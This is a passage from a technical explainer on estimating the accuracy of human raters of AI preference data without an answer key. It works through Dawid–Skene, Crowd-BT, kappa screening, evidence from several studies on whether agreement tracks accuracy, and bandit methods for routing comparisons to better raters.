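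The expectation step uses these estimates to calculate how likely each majority answer is to be right. The chance that Ana is wrong and the other two raters are right is 0.11 × 0.85 × 0.77 = 0.072. The chance that Ana is right and both of the others are wrong is 0.89 × 0.15 × 0.23 = 0.031. If either output is equally likely to be the better one, then when Ana disagrees with both of the others, the majority is right with probability 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.031), or about 70%.

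| Pattern | Pairs | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | 51 | 99.4% |
| Ana alone | 11 | 70.1% |
| Ben alone | 15 | 82.7% |
| Carla alone | 23 | 93.2% |

The maximisation step then rescores each rater, giving partial credit. Ana gets 0.994 points for each of the 51 unanimous pairs, 0.299 for each of the 11 pairs where Ana stood alone, 0.827 for each of the 15 where Ben did, and 0.932 for each of the 23 where Carla did. The total is 87.8 out of 100, so the new estimate of Ana's accuracy is 0.878. Ben's estimate falls to 0.824 and Carla's to 0.724.

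The estimates for Ben and Carla have moved towards their true values, while Ana's has moved slightly away. Further rounds gradually correct this. After four, the estimates are about 0.88, 0.81 and 0.70, and they eventually settle at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the same answer as the three-rater formula. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", but it can settle on whichever solution is nearest its starting point. Starting from the majority vote leads to the values above, while starting with every rater's accuracy well below one half leads to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

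At the final estimates, the majority is right only 51% of the time when Ana disagrees with both of the others. Ana's vote therefore counts nearly as much as theirs combined, whereas a simple majority vote would count every lone answer against a strong rater. Accurate raters can even outweigh a majority. Joglekar and colleagues describe three workers with error rates of 40% who answer "yes" and two with error rates of 10% who answer "no". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, "no" is correct with a probability of 96%.

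The full Dawid–Skene model estimates a table of error rates for each rater instead of one accuracy, and also estimates how often each answer is correct. In preference comparisons, the table can reveal a rater who habitually picks the left-hand output, because that rater would do well when the left output is better and badly when the right one is. The model also handles questions with more than two answers, such as comparisons where raters may declare a tie.

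The method is still in use. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same alternation to conflicting preference labels. It estimates each rater's reliability along with the preference the labels imperfectly reflect, then uses the reliabilities to weight the training data.

Joglekar and colleagues compared three methods on simulated workers, each with an error rate of 20% or 30%. The figures show how far the estimated error rate was from the true one, in percentage points.

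| Workers | Tasks | EM | Joglekar and colleagues' formula | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 500 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 200 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 500 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

EM and the formula give nearly the same results here, and both keep improving as tasks accumulate. With three workers, agreement with the majority hardly improves, because its error comes mainly from bias rather than too little data. The simulation satisfied conditional independence by design, so it doesn't show how the methods rank on real raters.

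### Crowd-BT: fitting raters and outputs together

Dawid–Skene treats every pair as a separate question with its own hidden answer, so it ignores what one comparison implies about another. If output X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X should be better than Z. A rater who prefers Z to X has probably made a mistake, even if nobody else judged that pair.

Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced, uses this structure by adding a rater-quality parameter to the Bradley–Terry model. Each rater has a number η (eta), the probability of reporting the true preference instead of its opposite. If the outputs have scores s(A) and s(B), and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the chance that the rater picks A is

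η·σ(s(A) − s(B)) + (1 − η)·σ(s(B) − s(A))

When A's score is 1.5 higher than B's, the plain Bradley–Terry model gives A an 82% chance of winning. For a rater with η = 0.9, Crowd-BT lowers this to 75%. A rater with η = 0.5 picks each output half the time regardless of the scores, so that rater's answers have no effect on the scores. If η is close to 0, the rater nearly always reports the opposite of the truth, and the model reverses those answers and uses them.

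The fitting procedure starts from the assumption that every rater is perfect and finds the scores that best explain the comparisons. It then holds the scores fixed and adjusts each η, and repeats both steps until the scores and η values stop changing. An output that won all its comparisons would get an infinite score, so Chen and colleagues add an imaginary output that ties with every real one, which pulls extreme scores back.

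Crowd-BT can estimate rater quality even when raters never judge the same pair. In one simulation, 100 raters made 4,000 comparisons among 100 items. When each comparison covered a different pair, estimated rater quality correlated with true quality at about 0.95, and the model put 94% to 96% of item pairs in the right order. When the raters instead made 20 judgments on each of 200 pairs, the correlation rose slightly, to about 0.97, but the share of pairs in the right order fell to about 80%.

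That result depends on items recurring, and each item in the simulation appeared in about 80 comparisons. In preference training, a prompt may have only two outputs, and one rater may compare them once. No chain of other comparisons connects those outputs, so nothing can contradict the rater. Rankings of several outputs help only if different raters judge overlapping sets. Another option is to compare each rater with a model trained on everyone's answers, although this measures the rater against a prediction of what other raters would choose. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which covers comparisons that receive few labels, avoids this by getting its information about reliability from the choice of language models that produce the two replies.

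Crowd-BT also has the mirror-image problem. When simulated raters were right only a third of the time on average and the method was initialized with every rater treated as perfect, it produced an almost reversed ranking, with 11% of pairs in the right order. Initializing it instead with each rater's score on five pairs with known answers raised this to 90%.

The gains were smaller on real data. Chen and colleagues asked 624 people which of two texts was harder to read and collected 12,728 comparisons of 491 documents. At its best setting, Crowd-BT put 69.8% of document pairs in the correct order, against 68.2% for the plain Bradley–Terry model. It also rated about half the people as perfect. People made only 20 comparisons each on average, so many of them could have got that rating by luck.

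A common remedy is to start from a prior, an initial expectation that a few answers cannot overturn. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI's understanding of emotion, uses one to estimate a separate η for each annotator and each aspect of emotion. It also warns in its appendix that η is a model's estimate for a particular task, not an independent measurement of accuracy.

### Recovering β

The parameter η describes carelessness well. A rater with η = 0.8 gets about 20% of comparisons wrong even when one output is plainly better. A rater with a low β makes mistakes mainly on close calls. With a quality gap of 1, a rater with η = 0.8 picks the better output 64% of the time, and a rater with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. With a gap of 6, these rates rise to 80% and 95%. Mistakes on very easy comparisons can therefore show which parameter describes a rater better.

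Although the scale of β is arbitrary, Freedman and colleagues prove that a rater's choices determine β up to a factor set by the compared pair. If a rater picks the better of two outputs with probability P, the Bradley–Terry formula rearranges to

β × (quality gap) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose one rater picks the better output 88% of the time and another 62% of the time on the same pair. The log-odds are about 2.0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the first rater's β is four times as large. The unknown gap cancels out of this ratio, so a developer can rank the raters from the ratio alone.

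Both raters must have judged the same pair, because success rates also depend on how difficult the pair is. Freedman and colleagues therefore use a common pair to put all the estimates on the same scale.

The theorem also assumes that the developer knows which of the two outputs is better. Without an answer key, the developer has to infer this from the other raters or assume that most raters are right. Estimating P requires repeated answers, but a person who sees the same pair 50 times will remember their earlier choice. So in practice a developer would have to combine answers from many pairs that are about equally difficult.

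Freedman and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated raters with β values of 0.01 and 1, and rescaled the estimates so that the larger was 1. They consider the estimates accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.061. That is a root-mean-square error of about 0.25, so the method could distinguish a near-random rater from a fairly reliable one but could not measure how close to random the weaker rater was.

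Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, jointly estimate each judge's sensitivity, like β, and each output's score from many different pairs. They prove that the comparisons determine all the sensitivities up to one common factor, provided that at least two outputs differ in quality. To fix the factor, they set the average logarithm of the sensitivities to zero, so a judge with a value of 2 is twice as sensitive as the typical judge in that pool. Values from different pools can't be compared directly.

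Xu and colleagues say that their parameter measures how sharply a judge responds to the ranking the model has learned, not whether the judge is correct. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a case like that of the two sales programs, in which one coding expert tends to prefer the correct answer and two generalists tend to prefer a polished one with a fatal bug. If their judgments are weighted equally, they favour the correct answer only 31% of the time, and collecting more of them only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. A single sensitivity per judge can't fix this, because the expert tends to prefer a different answer from the generalists, rather than the same answer less consistently.

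### A screening rule based on kappa

Developers don't need a full statistical model to screen raters. IBM researchers used a simpler rule when they built a dataset of arguments on topics such as vaccination and gambling, which Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, describe. In one task, people saw two arguments for the same side and said which one most people would prefer. The rule had three steps:

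1. Calculate kappa for every two raters who had judged at least 50 of the same items.
2. Average these values for each rater who had at least five of them.
3. Discard the rater's judgments if the average was too low.

For the argument pairs, the researchers discarded raters whose average kappa was below 0.15. In a separate task, people judged single arguments, and the researchers screened them with a cut-off of 0.35 on an easier question, whether the argument was for or against the topic. The rule did not apply to raters who had too little overlap with other raters, but they supplied only 1% to 3% of the judgments.

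The agreement identity gives a rough estimate of the accuracy needed to pass the cut-off for argument pairs. If raters choose each side equally often and their errors are independent, a rater's average kappa is that rater's edge multiplied by the average edge of the others. After all the screening, the average kappa was 0.42, which corresponds to a typical edge of about 0.65 and a typical accuracy of about 82%. A rater compared with such people would reach the cut-off of 0.15 with an edge of 0.23, or an accuracy of about 62%, so the cut-off was lenient. Accuracy here means predicting what most people would prefer, so agreement with other people is much closer to the target than it would be on a question of fact.

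A rater's average kappa depends partly on the accuracy of the raters they share items with. Suppose Ana is 80% accurate but shares items only with people who are 65% accurate, while Ben is 70% accurate and shares items with people who are 90% accurate. Ana's average kappa is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and Ben's is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so Ben looks better even though he is less accurate. The three-rater formula would correct this because it divides by how well the other raters agree with one another. The simple average also ranks raters correctly if everyone judges the same items, errors are independent, and the pool is better than chance.

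IBM screened raters with hidden test questions as well as kappa. These questions made up at least a fifth of each person's judgments, and the researchers removed anyone who failed 30% or more of the ones on argument pairs. With no outside answer key, they built the questions at first from large differences in the scores that other raters had given the arguments, and later from pairs on which at least 90% of raters agreed. The test questions, like kappa, therefore rewarded agreement with other raters.

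### How many comparisons raters should share

The worked examples used exact agreement rates, but a developer has to estimate them from a sample. If Ana and Ben would agree 74% of the time in the long run, their observed rate over 50 shared comparisons will typically be off by about 6 percentage points. The error grows when the formula converts agreement into accuracy, because it combines three uncertain numbers and divides by one of them.

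The table gives the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. The calculation assumes that all three raters judge the same comparisons and make errors independently. It uses a standard approximation, which is rough for 50 comparisons.

| Quantity estimated | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between Ana and Ben (true value 74%) | 6 points | 2 points |
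| Ana's accuracy (90%), with peers at 80% and 70% | 11 points | 3.5 points |
| Ana's accuracy, with two peers at 90% | 5 points | 1.6 points |
| Ana's accuracy, from an expert answer key | 4 points | 1.3 points |

With 50 comparisons and mediocre peers, a 95% interval for Ana's accuracy would stretch from below 70% to above 100%. About one time in twenty, Ben and Carla would agree on half the comparisons or fewer, and the formula would give no usable estimate. With 500 comparisons, the interval would extend about 7 points either side of the estimate, enough to distinguish Ana from Carla but barely enough to distinguish her from Ben. Scoring Ana against an answer key would give the same precision with about a seventh as many comparisons.

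IBM's minimum of 50 shared judgments is more reliable than this suggests, because the rule averages at least five kappas. For a rater near the cut-off, one kappa from 50 comparisons has a standard error of about 0.14. Averaging five reduces it to between 0.06 and 0.10, depending on how much the five sets of comparisons overlap. That is precise enough to catch people who click at random, but a rater whose true average is 0.25 could still fall below 0.15 by chance.

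Comparing a rater with more accurate peers helps as much as adding comparisons, and a developer can create a more accurate peer by taking the majority vote of several raters. The majority of 19 independent raters who are each 75% accurate is right about 99% of the time, which is almost as good as an answer key. If 40 raters are paid $3 a judgment, having them all judge the same 50 comparisons would cost $6,000, while 500 would cost $60,000, so a small shared set is often the better purchase. This saving disappears if the raters make the same errors, because their majority is then much less accurate than calculated.

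The confidence interval matters as much as the accuracy estimate, whatever the sample. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) argues that developers need intervals to tell error-prone workers from unlucky ones. Joglekar and colleagues suggest dismissing a worker only if even the optimistic end of the interval is unacceptable. In their simulations, this cost less than acting on the estimate alone for most cut-offs, though the two rules did about equally well when each had its best cut-off. When scoring workers for hiring, Li and Liu (2015), in *Cheaper and Better*, subtract a penalty that grows with the uncertainty of the accuracy estimate.

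### Leaving out the rater's own vote

A rater's agreement with the consensus is inflated when their own vote helps form it. Suppose a coin-flipper joins two raters who are each 80% accurate. The two good raters agree on 68% of pairs, and the coin-flipper matches them on half of those. They split on the other 32%, where the coin-flipper's vote decides the majority and so always matches it. The coin-flipper matches the consensus 66% of the time while contributing no information. With four good raters, this falls to 58%. The distortion shrinks as the panel grows, but panels of three are common in preference data.

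The solution is to compare each rater only with other raters. Joglekar and colleagues divide a rater's peers into two groups, take the majority answer of each group, and apply the three-rater formula to the rater and the two groups. They warn that adding raters can make a group less accurate. If one rater has a 10% error rate and two others have 40% error rates, their majority answer is wrong 21% of the time. They therefore add a peer to a group only if it narrows the confidence interval.

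### Comparisons of unequal difficulty

The agreement identity assumes that a rater is equally accurate on every comparison. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, and raters tend to make mistakes on the same hard ones. Even if their errors are independent within the easy comparisons and within the hard ones, they are not independent across the whole set, because one rater's mistake suggests that the comparison was hard and that another rater is more likely to get it wrong too.

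This can reverse a ranking. In the following invented example, half the pairs are easy and half are hard.

| Rater | Accuracy on easy pairs | Accuracy on hard pairs | True overall accuracy | Estimate from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 55% | 75% | 82% |
| Ben | 95% | 55% | 75% | 82% |
| Carla | 85% | 85% | 85% | 77% |

Ana and Ben agree on almost all the easy pairs, so the formula gives them both a high estimated accuracy across all pairs. Carla, the best rater, ranks last. A developer who kept the top two would lose the only rater who is much good at the hard comparisons.

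One remedy is to estimate accuracy separately for each level of difficulty. Joglekar and colleagues tried this on student grades from an online course. They called an assignment easy if more than 90% of graders agreed on whether it should pass, and hard otherwise, and their confidence intervals became more reliable. But under this rule, a hard comparison that nearly everyone gets wrong would count as easy. Splitting also works badly on hard pairs, where the developer needs it most. In the example, Ana and Ben would agree on 50.5% of the hard pairs, which the developer could not distinguish from guessing with 500 comparisons.

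*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends the Dawid–Skene model with parameters for how difficult each item is, how well it separates good raters from bad ones, and how easy it is to guess. Difficulty also makes it harder to tell whether raters err independently, because hard items alone can make their errors coincide. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) therefore sorts items into three difficulty levels, based on how much people disagreed about them, before testing whether AI judges' errors are independent.

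## How well agreement has predicted accuracy

Estimating accuracy from agreement depends on assumptions that real people may not satisfy, so researchers need to test it on tasks whose answers they can check. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) used four such tasks in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*. They ranked people by how often each person agreed with the others, then checked who had been right.

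### Doctors, forecasters and city sizes

For each person, Kurvers and colleagues calculated the average share of cases on which that person gave the same answer as another member of the pool. They call this decision similarity. If people make errors independently, the agreement identity implies that two people in a pool of N will differ in expected similarity by

difference in accuracy × (N − 2)/(N − 1) × (2m − 1)

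where m is the average accuracy of everyone else in the pool. If m is above one half, the more accurate person has the higher expected similarity. If m is below one half, the ranking is upside down.

In a pool of ten people whose accuracies run from 55% to 100% in steps of five points, the most accurate person will agree with the others 75% of the time on average, and the least accurate 53%. Ranking people by agreement therefore puts them in the correct order of accuracy, but the gap between best and worst is 22 points instead of 45.

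Kurvers and colleagues then simulated groups of ten whose errors coincided. They made one member an opinion leader and rearranged the others' right and wrong answers to match the leader's more closely, keeping each person's number of right answers the same. When average accuracy exceeded one half, similarity still correlated positively with accuracy, except in simulations with very few decisions and the strongest dependence between people. The simulation treated everyone alike, but Kurvers and colleagues warn that the relationship can fail if some subgroups share errors more than others do.

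The real data covered 101 radiologists judging 155 mammograms, 40 dermatologists judging 108 images of skin lesions, 90 forecasters predicting 94 geopolitical events, and 99 students who each made 1,000 judgments about which of two US cities was larger. The rank correlation between similarity and accuracy was 0.56 for the radiologists, 0.83 for the dermatologists, and 0.84 for both the forecasters and the students. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

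The weaker result for mammograms may be partly due to how rare cancer was. Only 27 of the 155 women had it, so a radiologist who never recalled anyone for further tests would be right 83% of the time but miss every cancer. Kurvers and colleagues allowed for this when they measured accuracy, by averaging the results for women with and without cancer, but they measured similarity by plain agreement. This problem should affect preference data less if the developer shuffles which output appears on the left.

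To test whether similarity could be used for selection, Kurvers and colleagues ranked people by similarity on some of the cases and measured the accuracy of the top-ranked people on others. About 20 to 30 decisions per person were enough to identify high performers reliably. The top half did substantially better than average, and the top 25% and top 5% did better still. The paper plots these gains as curves but does not state their size in the text.

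The same approach worked for groups of three that decided by majority vote. The groups whose members agreed most with one another tended to be the most accurate. Small gains in individual accuracy matter in such groups. If three independent people each improve from 70% to 80% accuracy, the accuracy of their majority vote rises from 78% to 90%, so a one-third reduction in each person's errors cuts the group's errors by about half.

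Twenty or thirty decisions were enough for selection, far fewer than the hundreds needed to measure one rater's accuracy against two mediocre peers. This is partly because each person had between 39 and 100 peers, whose individual errors largely averaged out. Picking the better half of a pool also takes less precision than estimating anyone's accuracy. Selection worked in pools as small as three too, but a developer with so few raters should plan on more shared comparisons.

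On cases that most people got right, agreement predicted accuracy because the best performers resembled one another, while poor performers went wrong in many different ways. Where the majority was wrong, similarity did not predict accuracy, and selecting people by it did not find those who could solve the cases. Ranking people by their agreement with the majority gave much the same results, so bandit methods that reward raters for matching a majority vote should also identify accurate raters only where the majority is right.

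The benefit of selecting raters also depends on how much they differ. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined how consistently people rated harmful requests in the PluriHarms data and found that consistency varied smoothly, with no separate cluster of bad raters. If accuracy varies in the same way, any cut-off will exclude some raters who are almost as accurate as some it keeps.

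### From diagnoses to AI outputs

Much preference data cannot be used for the same test. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, wanted to compare pools of raters on four datasets but had to drop two. PRISM assigned one person to each conversation, so no two people judged the same item, and the published version of HelpSteer2 contained combined scores without rater identities.

MultiPref can be used to test whether agreement predicts accuracy, because two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of its 10,461 comparisons. The experts had graduate degrees in the relevant subject, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). If agreement is a good sign of accuracy, two crowdworkers who agree should usually match two experts who agree. On the 2,885 comparisons where both pairs were unanimous, the pairs gave the same verdict 76.4% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The other 14.4% involved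 ties.

The 9.2% is not the crowdworkers' error rate. If all four raters were 82% accurate, made errors independently and never declared a tie, unanimous pairs would name opposite winners about 9% of the time. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, Jha compared the benchmark's authors with recruited experts and found a similar reversal rate of 8.5%. The experts in MultiPref were also an unreliable standard, since the two who judged each comparison gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time.

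Jha tested three AI judges, and all matched the crowd's majority more often than the experts', by 4 to 7 percentage points. A developer who used one of them in place of an expert answer key would therefore tend to favour raters who agree with the crowd.

An older test of 209 pairs, from *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, gave similar results. The trained in-house raters and the public gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%, so in most of their disagreements one group saw a tie. AI labels agreed with the trained raters 64% of the time and with the public 44% of the time, but this was measured on 85 follow-up examples rather than all 209 pairs, and staff had picked those examples mainly because the two groups disagreed on them. Because these cases were unusually contentious, the paper's main text is wrong to compare the 64% with the 70% as evidence that AI raters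 are less consistent with experts than people are.

Agreement tracked expert judgment more closely in hate-speech labelling. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an outside expert relabelled 120 TikTok items without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert matched the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The expert's average kappa with individual crowdworkers was 0.65, compared with 0.47 among the crowdworkers. Under the assumptions of the three-rater formula, and if both labels were equally common, these kappas would imply that a typical crowdworker was about 84% accurate and the expert about 97%. The same numbers could also arise if the expert and the crowd shared some mistakes.

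Training raters on the same guidelines can produce both high agreement and high measured accuracy. In *Play Favorites* (2025), all three in-house raters agreed on 81% of their judgments of AI outputs. Their accuracy averaged 91% on 210 outputs that a more experienced team had labelled. Both teams had learned the same guidelines, so accuracy here means applying them as the more experienced team did.

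Crowdworkers do worse on other material. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared crowdworkers and language models with human coders on texts from 14 research papers. Krippendorff's alpha with the coders averaged 0.20 for crowdworkers and 0.33 for language models.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbots' answers to the kinds of questions patients ask. The laypeople gave all the chatbots similarly favourable ratings. They also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. Fifteen raters are too few for firm conclusions, but if laypeople all rate every answer highly, their agreement cannot show which answer is medically better.

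*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) created a partial answer key for legal work by telling an AI model to write documents at three levels of quality. When 51 practising lawyers compared the documents, they chose the version intended to be better 66.9% of the time and matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time. Pooling the judgments worked much better, producing an order with an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended one.

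But the better documents were usually longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated some of the weaker ones to reverse the length difference, and had lawyers judge the new pairs. They estimate that length was linked to about two thirds of the margin above chance by which lawyers preferred the better version. If that share applies to all the judgments, length was linked to about 11 of the 17 percentage points above 50%. This is not necessarily a bias, because longer legal analysis may be better. But a visible cue such as length can raise both agreement and measured accuracy, and the two averages alone do not show whether the lawyers who agreed most with their colleagues were the most accurate.

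### Training on comparisons that people agree about

A developer's main concern is how the trained model behaves, and cleaner labels do not always improve that. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of movements, and the simulator's reward function provided the correct answers.

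After the first round of judgments, the researchers trained one version on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, one on 100 random pairs and one on the 100 pairs with the lowest agreement. The table shows each version's reward as a share of the reward achieved by training directly on the true reward function.

| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random | 66% | 87% | 101% |
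| 100 with the most agreement | 55% | 56% | 108% |
| 100 with the least agreement | 44% | 49% | 87% |

The lowest-agreement pairs gave the worst results on all three tasks, so agreement was somewhat informative. But for standing and walking, keeping only the highest-agreement pairs gave worse results than choosing pairs at random. For running, it gave slightly better results, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. The test covered early training, and because only 173 pairs were usable, 27 appeared in both the highest-agreement and lowest-agreement sets.

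One likely reason is that filtering by agreement removes most close calls from the reward model's training data, since people agree most when one movement is plainly better. Random mistakes also do less damage than you would expect from their number. If people pick the better of two similar movements 70% of the time, a reward model that sees many such comparisons can still learn which kind is better. But a mistake that everyone makes does not cancel out, and it produces high agreement.

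In the first round of the same experiment, the crowd's majority labels matched the answer key on 75% of pairs for walking and 58% for running. Yet training on the crowd's labels gave better results than training on labels that matched the key perfectly, with scores of 87% against 69% for walking. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to ties. People often saw no difference between the two options, but the answer key always had a winner, even when the difference was trivial.

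Later in training the pattern reversed. Agreement among people rose from a kappa of about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, but after the last round the figures trained on human judgments fell behind those trained on the answer key, scoring 61% against 96% for standing. In one example, a figure that people's choices had trained to "walk" was actually running, with both feet off the ground. People could recognise roughly the right movement but could not guide the figure through the final improvements.

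Averaging can also hide differences in labels. Expert and crowd labels in MultiPref disagreed on many individual comparisons, but when Jha used them to rank the six language models, both gave the same order. With ten models spread over the same range, Jha estimates an 86% chance that switching between expert and crowd labels would change at least one model's rank. A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that the individual labels are good enough to train on.

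Metcalf and colleagues filtered comparisons rather than raters. Removing a rater leaves the hard comparisons for other raters to judge, so their result does not show that selecting raters by agreement fails, but it does mean that a developer should not judge a selection rule only by how much agreement it produces.

### When experts are the only standard

For some tasks, researchers have nothing to check experts' judgments against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes an Anthropic benchmark that tests whether AI models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. A proposal's value depends partly on how future AI systems behave, so nobody can look up the right answer.

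Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four people judging each. At first, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Overall agreement did not improve (it was 49% afterwards), but agreement on judgments that researchers reported being strongly confident in rose from 59% to 68%. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between people from different discussion pairs, so the increase was not simply the result of two people persuading each other.

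The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, with a limit on how often any proposal could appear. Other researchers agree with these labels an estimated 77% of the time, and the best AI model in the August 2026 tests, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

The 77% figure depends on several choices. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from people outside the original discussion pair and compared the two scores, which could come from different people. The scores differed for 85 of the 92 pairs. Other ways of limiting repeated proposals gave figures between 70% and 82%. Using only cases where the same person had scored both proposals gave 83%, but covered just 50 pairs.

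The 77% that Baig and colleagues call an estimate of expert accuracy measures agreement between experts on comparisons chosen for being clear-cut. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels, so the "correct" answer is often that person's opinion. An AI model or a new rater who scored 90% would be very good at predicting these researchers' judgments, but might not be good at choosing research. Someone who spotted a promising idea that the researchers had undervalued would score lower for it.

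If each pair has a right answer, and researchers are equally accurate and make errors independently, 77% agreement would imply that each is right about 87% of the time. If they share a mistaken belief about which techniques will work, they could agree just as often but be right much less often. The benchmark cannot distinguish these cases, so it shows that combining discussion with a confidence filter makes experts more consistent, but not that it makes them more accurate.

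Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct both. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts that future experiments might settle, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, researchers weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently, and these disagreements may have no right answer for agreement to predict.

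### Results by type of task

| Task | Was there a checkable answer? | How well did agreement track it? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing melanoma, forecasting events, comparing city sizes | Yes | Strongly: correlations of 0.83 to 0.84 | Kurvers and colleagues |
| Reading mammograms | Yes | Moderately: correlation of 0.56 | Kurvers and colleagues |
| Cases from these tasks that most people got wrong | Yes | Not at all | Kurvers and colleagues |
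| Judging simulated movement | Yes, the simulator's reward | Poorly as a guide to training: high-agreement pairs did no better than random ones overall | Metcalf and colleagues |
| Comparing legal documents | Partly: the quality the AI was told to produce | Pooled judgments recovered the intended order, but length may explain much of this | Yang and colleagues |
| Labelling hate speech | No, only one expert's judgment | Closely: the expert matched 88% of majority labels and 96% of unanimous ones | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
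| Comparing general chatbot replies | No, only the preferences of experts who often disagreed | Partly: unanimous crowd and expert pairs gave the same verdict 76% of the time | Jha |
| Choosing between AI safety proposals | No | Unknown, because agreement with researchers is the only standard | Baig and colleagues |

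## Sending more comparisons to better raters with a bandit

Kurvers and colleagues had everyone judge some cases, then ranked the people to find the accurate ones. A developer who pays for every judgment may not want to wait for a ranking. A bandit algorithm scores raters while they work and gradually sends more comparisons to those who score well. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler who doesn't know which machine pays best has to spend some coins finding out, and wants to spend the rest on that machine.

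### Rewards and regret

In rater selection, each rater corresponds to one machine. Every round, the algorithm sends a comparison to one rater and scores the answer. In a simple version, this score, called the reward, can be 1 if the answer matches an expert label and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm gets an answer only from the rater it chose, so it has to balance trying the others (exploration) against using the rater with the best record (exploitation).

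Regret is the average number of correct answers lost by not sending every comparison to the best rater. Suppose that Ana is 90% accurate, Ben 80% and Carla 70%, as in the earlier examples. Each comparison sent to Ben instead of Ana loses 0.1 correct answers on average, and each one sent to Carla loses 0.2. Sharing 1,000 comparisons equally therefore loses about 100 correct answers. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of comparisons, so the average loss per comparison shrinks towards zero.

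### Three selection rules, worked by hand

Three rules are common:

- ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy) picks a rater at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise picks the rater with the highest average reward so far.
- An upper-confidence-bound rule adds a bonus to each rater's average and picks the highest total. One version of the bonus is √(3 ln t / 2n), where t is the round and n is the number of comparisons the rater has judged. Raters with short records get a large bonus.
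- Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each rater's accuracy. It draws a random number from each distribution and picks the rater with the highest draw.

Suppose each rater judges one comparison in the first three rounds. Ana, the best rater, happens to get hers wrong, while Ben and Carla get theirs right. The table shows the confidence-bound rule from the fourth round on, with invented results.

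| Round | Ana's total | Ben's total | Carla's total | Comparison goes to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.44 | 2.44 | 2.44 | Ben (random tie-break) | Right |
| 5 | 1.55 | 2.10 | 2.55 | Carla | Wrong |
| 6 | 1.64 | 2.16 | 1.66 | Ben | Right |
| 7 | 1.71 | 1.99 | 1.71 | Ben | Wrong |
| 8 | 1.77 | 1.63 | 1.75 | Ana | Right |

By round 8, Ben has been right three times out of four, but Ana's bonus has grown enough for her to get another comparison. Under ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, Ana's chance of getting the fourth comparison would be only 3.3%. If the others kept higher averages, she would wait about 30 rounds for another comparison.

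Thompson sampling falls between the two. If it starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, Ana has a 1 in 15 chance of getting the fourth comparison. With the records from just before round 8, the chances are about 64% for Ben, 25% for Carla and 10% for Ana.

Eight rounds are too few for the confidence-bound rule to improve on choosing raters at random. It gave Ben four comparisons and Ana and Carla two each, and both methods have an expected loss of 0.8 correct answers. Over 1,000 comparisons, by a rough calculation, the rule would give Ana about 690, Ben 210 and Carla 100, for an expected loss of about 41 correct answers, compared with 100 for random choice. Once ε-greedy has identified Ana as the best rater, it loses only about 10 correct answers per 1,000 comparisons, but it keeps losing them at that rate because it never explores less.

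The same rules can choose between artificial raters. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) uses Thompson sampling to pick one reward model to label each preference pair, and reports better results than using the same reward model for every pair or combining several.

### Choosing a group each round

If the reward depends on a majority vote, the algorithm has to choose several raters at once. The simplest method is to calculate the same totals and choose the few raters with the highest. Researchers call this version a combinatorial bandit.

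The number of raters matters as well as who they are. Ana alone is right 90% of the time. If errors are independent, a majority vote of Ana, Ben and Carla is right 90.2% of the time, for three times the price. Joglekar and colleagues warned that adding weaker raters can even lower accuracy. Li and Liu cite evidence that three to six good raters often beat a much larger crowd.

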